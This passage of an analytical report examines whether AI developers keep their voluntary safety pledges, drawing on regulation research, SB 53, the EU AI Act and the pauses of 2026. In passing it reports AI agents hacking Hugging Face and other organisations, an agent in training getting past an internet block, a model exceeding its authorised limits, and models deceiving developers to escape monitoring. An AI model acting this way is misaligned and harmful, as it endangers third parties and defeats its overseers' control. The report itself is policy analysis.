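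Employees probably achieve more than the public record shows. If an engineer objects in a meeting and the company reruns a test, the press doesn't report it. Anthropic's admission that it ran a round of tests late suggests that someone inside the company was checking the dates. Such internal pressure is most likely to work when the pledge is precise and easy to keep.

The known cases still suggest that employees mainly expose a company's retreat from its pledges and slow it only a little. They are a bigger obstacle to a company that wants to ignore a pledge in secret than to one that rewrites it openly, because a published change leaves them nothing to leak. Employees who disagree with the change then have to persuade their managers or leave.

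## Is there a credible threat of law behind AI pledges?

Industries often adopt a code to make a new law seem unnecessary, as chemical makers did after Bhopal. A company with that motive has little reason to keep its promises once a law no longer seems likely. The strength of the threat of legislation may therefore help explain why some codes worked better than others, and help predict whether AI developers will keep their pledges.

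### How does the threat of a law change what companies do?

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) how the threat of a law can lead an industry to regulate itself. Supporters of a new law have to spend time and money organising and lobbying for it. If the industry voluntarily cleans up enough, the law would add too little to justify that effort. The industry therefore does just enough to prevent a campaign, which is less than the law would have required.

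Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and a campaign for it costs 20 and succeeds half the time. (These numbers simplify the argument and don't come from the paper.) If the industry's voluntary effort is already worth v, a campaign pays only if

0.5 × (100 − v) > 20

The industry can therefore prevent a campaign by making v at least 60.

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary effort needed to prevent it |
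|---|---|
| 75% | 73 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 20% or less | 0 |

Maxwell and his colleagues tested the idea on toxic emissions in US states around 1990, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Emissions fell faster in states with more members. Those members may also have put pressure on companies in other ways, for example by complaining to local newspapers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the threat of regulation.

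The threat of a law is less likely to have a lasting effect on promises than on equipment. A chemical firm that installs a scrubber to head off a law still has the scrubber after campaigners stop pressing for the law, but an AI developer can publish a pledge and rewrite it once legislators lose interest.

The history of AI pledges loosely fits this pattern. Companies made the first joint pledge in 2023, when the Biden administration was considering regulation. Several of them loosened their own policies in 2025 and early 2026, under an administration that opposed regulation, and they made new promises in September 2026, after the hacking incidents revived calls for legislation. But competition also grew over those years, and California passed its AI safety law while companies were loosening their policies, so the timing is weak evidence that the threat of law caused these changes.

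### When do companies follow through?

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied promises of self-policing by US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that reported their own violations, fixed them and took steps to prevent them from recurring. Short and Toffel treated a facility's use of this offer as a commitment to self-policing, and examined whether the facility's compliance then improved.

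Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor compliance record.

The two studies measured different kinds of pressure, so the result about explicit threats does not necessarily contradict Maxwell and his colleagues. A company that expects stricter laws in a few years has reason to cut its emissions now, while one that receives a threatening letter can relieve the pressure by signing a pledge. The White House accord of September 2026 looks more like the second case, because companies signed it within weeks of embarrassing disclosures. The result about explicit threats therefore suggests that the accord needs close monitoring.

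The facilities Short and Toffel studied also had to obey the Clean Air Act whether or not they promised anything, and inspectors could visit them. Self-policing supplemented regulation. Their study is therefore poor support for relying on self-policing alone, which is roughly what US federal policy does with AI.

### Will Washington regulate, or stop the states from doing so?

The threat of federal law is weak. The accord has no penalty, and President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). But an executive order can't repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

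By October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The draft House bill that would override state laws on model development for three years might become a fourth. None had removed California's law by the time the state sued OpenAI in November. In September, however, a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers.

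Several developers have asked for federal rules, which is not what we would expect from companies trying to avoid regulation. They may sincerely want rules that bind their rivals. But a mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws could also suit a developer better than no federal law. A pledge such as the accord might help developers get such a law by giving Congress a ready-made list of modest duties.

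### Which laws already bind developers?

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is the law most directly connected to pledges. It applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using a model inside the company. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

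The law requires the company to describe how it approaches each subject. It doesn't set the thresholds or require any particular safeguard, and no official has to approve the description.

Under *California SB 53* (2025), a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can sue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, or $1 million roughly every 12 minutes. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million while amending the bill. They also dropped a requirement, described in an earlier Assembly analysis, for yearly outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols.

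Without audits, the state has limited means to do the kind of monitoring that Short and Toffel found useful. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition of an incident is narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the July attack on Hugging Face apparently caused none of these. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could reasonably argue that even a serious break-in fell outside the definition.

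The incident reports are confidential, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals, so customers and journalists won't be able to use the reports to compare developers. But the attorney general's office has been trying to understand the industry better. In November 2025 it planned to hire "investigative technologists" in addition to its AI expert, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

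New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which could provide some of the checking that California's law lacks.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because a company's duties don't depend on its promises. A company that deleted a safeguard from its own policy would still have to control the risk the safeguard addressed. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

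These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine general-purpose AI developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from those nine months alone would be about $1 billion. A fine of that size might make a company delay a release, but the power was only a few months old at the end of 2026.

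As of early December 2026, no fine was publicly known under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and Illinois's audits were more than a year away. Companies therefore knew what powers the law gave officials, but not how strictly officials would use them.

### What happens when a company's own words become law?

Under SB 53, a developer that makes a specific promise can break the law by doing something that might be legal for a developer that made a vaguer one. Suppose one developer promises an outside test before every release and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both release a model after testing it only in-house, the first has broken the law, but the second may have complied.

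Under Responsible Care, a member that ignored a precise rule faced nothing worse than pressure from its trade association. An AI developer in California, by contrast, can be taken to court for breaking a precise rule that it wrote itself. But it can also change the rule first, as long as it explains the change. The current version of a developer's rules is therefore legally enforceable, while adherence to the original version depends on public opinion.

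An early dispute showed how much the wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards in case the model pursued goals of its own. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had complied, but called the wording ambiguous. The company said the safeguards were meant for models that combined this level of hacking ability with the ability to act independently for long periods. OpenAI may have intended that all along, but outsiders learned of its interpretation only after the release.

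A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a document separate from the framework that the law obliges it to follow. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. A promise that appears only in the scaling policy may therefore not count as part of the framework. The law does forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. But it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it is hard to prove that a company never meant to keep a promise it later dropped.

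### Do companies keep more promises, or make fewer?

Making pledges enforceable could lead companies to keep them more often or to promise less. A $1 million fine is too small to have much of either effect by itself. A court's finding that a company broke its safety framework would matter more, because customers would hear of it and other plaintiffs could use it.

There is little evidence yet that companies have kept more of their promises since SB 53 took effect. The serious incidents of 2026 happened while the law was in force, but it mainly requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so an incident doesn't prove a violation. Measuring the law's effect would require knowing how often companies broke their frameworks before 2026, which nobody was checking.

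The evidence that companies promise less is more suggestive. Anthropic removed its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and a company worried about lawsuits would prefer non-binding goals like those in its new roadmap. But the push for that revision began seven months before the governor signed the law, and OpenAI and Google had added their clauses about competitors by then. Fear of enforcement therefore can't have started the trend, though it may have affected the drafting.

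Website privacy policies give a longer record of what happens when voluntary promises become enforceable. American websites wrote them largely voluntarily in the 1990s, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to treat a broken privacy promise as deception. Ryan Amos and colleagues collected more than a million versions for *Privacy Policies over Time* (2021). They found that over two decades the median policy doubled in length and became harder to read, and that policies consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. New privacy laws also required companies to add text, so the growth wasn't only a response to the FTC. Still, the record suggests that making promises enforceable doesn't necessarily make them clearer.

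Companies could both keep simple promises more reliably and make fewer demanding ones. A law can prevent the second effect by setting a minimum. SB 53 does this for disclosure, because a developer must at least describe its thresholds, but only the European law also requires the developer to reduce the risk.

### Can older laws enforce a pledge?

California's first major case after the hacking incidents relied on older law. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control.

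OpenAI disputes these allegations. It told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The older laws may be more powerful than the new one. California's unfair competition law has long allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, 400 customers would match SB 53's maximum for one violation. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

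Even a state with subpoena power can struggle to find out what happened. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the attacks in the complaint "may just be the tip of the iceberg" because OpenAI had not answered detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

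Federal officials can use deception law too. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically obtains an order forbidding further deception and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. The inquiry could therefore lead to penalties for breaking some pledges, but probably not quickly.

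Negligence law asks whether a company took reasonable care. In a 1932 case, an American court held a tugboat owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio, although tugs commonly sailed without one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. The case shows that common practice in an industry doesn't excuse carelessness, but not that every voluntary standard is a legal duty. Courts often accept a company's own policy as evidence of what it could have done, without requiring the company to meet it. This limit is sensible because a stricter rule would discourage companies from promising more than the minimum.

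Kierans and colleagues also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of safety decisions can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. This gives an AI developer a selfish reason to keep its pledge and document doing so. The same records would hurt a developer that ignored warnings, so its lawyers might prefer that it keep fewer.

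Investors can also sue. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders accused its directors of failing to monitor safety, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. The White House accord might strengthen such claims, because a board committee that receives safety reports can't easily claim it was uninformed. But courts often dismiss claims based on vague assurances, which gives companies another reason to keep their pledges vague.

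The main objection to these routes is that they usually begin after the harm. Boeing's shareholders sued after hundreds of people had died, and a developer responsible for a much larger disaster might not have enough money to compensate the victims. The threat of liability can still encourage care in advance, but less so if managers think a disaster is unlikely or expect that one would bankrupt the company anyway.

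California's suit is a partial answer, because the state acted after an attack that apparently injured nobody and asked for changes to prevent worse. SB 53 also allows the state to penalize a company for violating its own safety framework before any harm occurs. Both are slow compared with the pace of AI releases. The state sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days later. A judge can order temporary changes before a trial, but a final ruling could easily concern models the company has long since replaced.

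## Does the record of AI pledges so far resemble that of earlier codes?

The record of AI pledges resembles that of earlier codes in some ways. The companies that signed the White House commitments first have done more to fulfill them than those that signed later, as was also true of the electric utilities in Climate Challenge. Developers have mostly kept promises that were easy to keep and visible to outsiders, while four of the leading ones have weakened or dropped their promises to pause. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own training and held back new models, which put them at some disadvantage.

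### How well have companies kept the White House commitments?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For red-teaming, for example, the indicators are whether the company tests its models with its own staff, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the risks that the commitments list. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 signatories, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

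The average score was 54% in the published paper's abstract, 53.3% in its results section, and 53% in the abstract of the preprint by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13.3% (four indicators).

Companies scored highest on promises that required little of them or helped sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for marking AI-made sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that generate either and so passed without doing anything.

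Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic had publicly described a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights might help someone steal them. The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

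The vague wording of the commitments makes any score debatable. In 2024 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which the wording arguably allowed. Someone who reads the commitments literally can therefore find fairly high adherence where a stricter grader finds about half.

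### Did later signers do less?

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |

The July signers scored 24 points higher than the September signers. This resembles the result for Climate Challenge, where Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that early joiners cut their emissions more than outsiders and late joiners did not. On these scores, the signers' average would have dropped from 69% to 56% when the September group joined, and to 53% when Apple did.

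The date of signing may have little to do with a company's score, however. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, and none of the later signers did. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. One company can't show whether signing early matters by itself, especially one that had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, but Inflection's score doesn't suggest that it does.

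Membership of the forum may not be the cause either. The forum publishes guidance that could help members keep their commitments, but its members are also among the largest and best-funded developers. They can afford staff to run tests and write long documents about them, which is what the researchers looked for.

The later signers are also in different businesses. Palantir and Salesforce mainly sell software to other organisations, so a promise to protect the weights of frontier models is less relevant to them than to OpenAI. This explains only a small part of the gap, because the points for protecting weights, about eight in total and all earned by the July signers, added roughly 4 percentage points to that group's average. The difference in business also helped some later signers, since companies that make no images or sound got full points on the pledge to mark such content.

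The July signers had 17 months to publish their evidence and the September signers had 15, so the difference in time explains little of the gap in scores between these two main groups. Time could explain more of Apple's score, since Apple had only five months.

Unlike Delmas and Montes-Sancho, Wang and colleagues did not adjust for company size and compared signatories only with one another. Their results therefore can't show whether signing led Salesforce or Nvidia to do more.

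### Did companies publish the frameworks they promised in Seoul?

The Seoul commitments set a clearer test, because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven signatories that had published a framework. That version is undated, so some of the eleven may have published slightly late. METR (2025) counted twelve in March.

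| Safety framework | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | Magic |
| Published by March 2025 | None | Nvidia |
| Published a related document instead | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

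Ten of the original sixteen signers had published a framework by about the deadline, compared with one of the four later signers. The comparison is hardly fair, because the British government added those four to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) only three days before the deadline.

Most of the companies that missed the deadline have still not published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve companies with frameworks in December. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Nobody penalised them, as one would expect from a text without sanctions.

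Some companies published a framework but still did not keep the promise. The Midas Project concluded that most signatories had not kept all of it, and its press release, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Meta, xAI and Mistral. Dataconomy reported that xAI's draft covered only unspecified future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would finish the document by 10 May 2025, missed that deadline too, and published a final version in August.

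It is hard to say how many of these frameworks exist because of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published theirs when they signed. But several other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in February 2025, which suggests the deadline mattered. This timing is some of the best evidence that an AI pledge changed what companies did, although all they had to do was publish a document.

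Alibaba and DeepSeek, two large developers that did not sign in Seoul, had published no framework by June 2026. Of the seven signatories that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded that summer, five had one. This comparison is very small, and nationality explains the difference about as well as signing does, because both non-signers are Chinese and Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the seven signatories, had not published a framework either. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that self-governance is less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that developers there rely on it less because China already regulates AI.

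### What do the 2026 grades add?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected company documents, news reports, test results and answers to its own survey, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and a B is worth 3.0.

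| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four of the eight companies that the institute graded both times got a lower grade in 2026, and only Meta got a higher one. But the changes are a poor measure of decay. OpenAI missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02, though the institute still gives it a C+ in the text of its report. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military uses of AI, to the 35 it kept from the previous edition. Both are in the "current harms" area, so a company could lose marks there for something it had been doing all along.

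The new indicators can't easily explain every fall. A drop of one full letter in one area lowers the overall score by about 0.17 points, which would be more than enough to account for OpenAI's lower grade. But xAI must have lost at least 0.35 points, assuming the grade boundaries stayed the same. To lose that much from that area alone, it would have had to fall by more than two letters there.

The grades also measure more than adherence. Meta's grade rose partly because the experts thought its new framework identified risks in more detail, but they also found it had retreated from its pause commitment. A company with no pledges could earn a high grade by behaving well.

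The Future of Life Institute has strong views on AI policy. In 2023 it organised an open letter asking developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of its graders share its concerns. Its views also enter the grades directly. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If the experts weighted every indicator in that area equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall grade, so removing them would change little. The experts' general outlook could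 matter more, because they chose the weights.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Customers can download Mistral's models and add whatever safety controls they need, so the company thinks it makes little sense to judge the developer's own controls. This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards, but a weak excuse for having no safety framework. Mistral promised a framework in Seoul, and a company with open models can still say which risks would stop it from releasing a model.

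The institute's most important finding about pledges is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and that some had made them conditional on what competitors do. This finding depends less on anyone's outlook, because readers can confirm it by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, including those of all four companies. Both findings can be true, because a promise to halt can have exceptions based on what rivals do, and Anthropic removed its promise only in February 2026.

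This is better evidence of decay than the grades or the White House scores because it follows the same companies over time. But it covers only what the pledges demand, and a company could soften the text without changing its behavior. Wang and colleagues scored conduct more directly, but only at one date. They have released their search scripts and sources, so someone could repeat the scoring with evidence to the end of 2026 and see which companies were keeping their pledges less well.

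### Did pledges cause the pauses of 2026?

A few months after the institute finished collecting its evidence, two of the four companies began to stop work voluntarily.

| When in 2026 | What the company stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
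| August | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks | It found that its models had broken into three organisations |
| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet block |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests |
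| November | Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one | It judged that its safeguards were not ready |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the pause in September. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed the report.

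Most of the pauses came soon after an incident, but OpenAI's framework may also have required some of them. As quoted by METR, it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development" for a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was. The August pauses were therefore a precaution that the framework encouraged but did not clearly require.

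The case for a duty to pause is stronger in September. OpenAI had by then placed Astra at the Critical level, and an agent that gets past an internet block is evidence that the safeguards during training were insufficient. The same reasoning probably applies to GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework does not list overstepping authorised limits as a separate danger category, but a model that was expert at hacking and ignored instructions about where to stop would be hard to call safe.

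By November, Anthropic's policy required a delay only if no competitor was close, so the company probably had no duty to pause that month. Its pause is the best evidence that a company may stop without being required to.

A pledge can affect what a developer does even if an incident comes first. OpenAI's framework gave its safety staff a rule to cite after the Hugging Face attack had shown what the models could do, and without the framework the company might have settled for a quick repair. Separating the pledge's effect from the incident's would require seeing how a developer with no pledge responds to a similar incident, or how a developer with one responds to crossing a threshold when nothing has gone wrong. A handful of pauses at two companies can't provide that comparison.

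By December most of the pauses had ended or were no longer holding up new products. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, so it must have resumed at least some of the work it paused in September. Its customers waited 18 to 48 days longer for a new model than they would have for an October release. The release doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the fault in GPT-6.1. Anthropic's November pause was still in force in early December, and training of its next model was due to begin in January. It is unclear whether Anthropic's external cybersecurity evaluations had resumed.

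These pauses demanded more of the companies than publishing a framework did, but they don't prove that AI developers are more careful than chemical companies were. King and Lenox studied yearly emissions, and a two-week plant shutdown to repair a safety valve would not have stood out in their data. The public also learns about pauses mainly from company announcements, and a company that carries on after a similar incident has no reason to announce it.

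The pauses show that a company can do more than it has promised. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute complained that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported a pause only if companies in several countries stopped together, and that none had committed to stopping first. OpenAI and Anthropic then each stopped some work on their own for weeks at a time. These pauses don't show what either company would do if the safeguards took a year to build.
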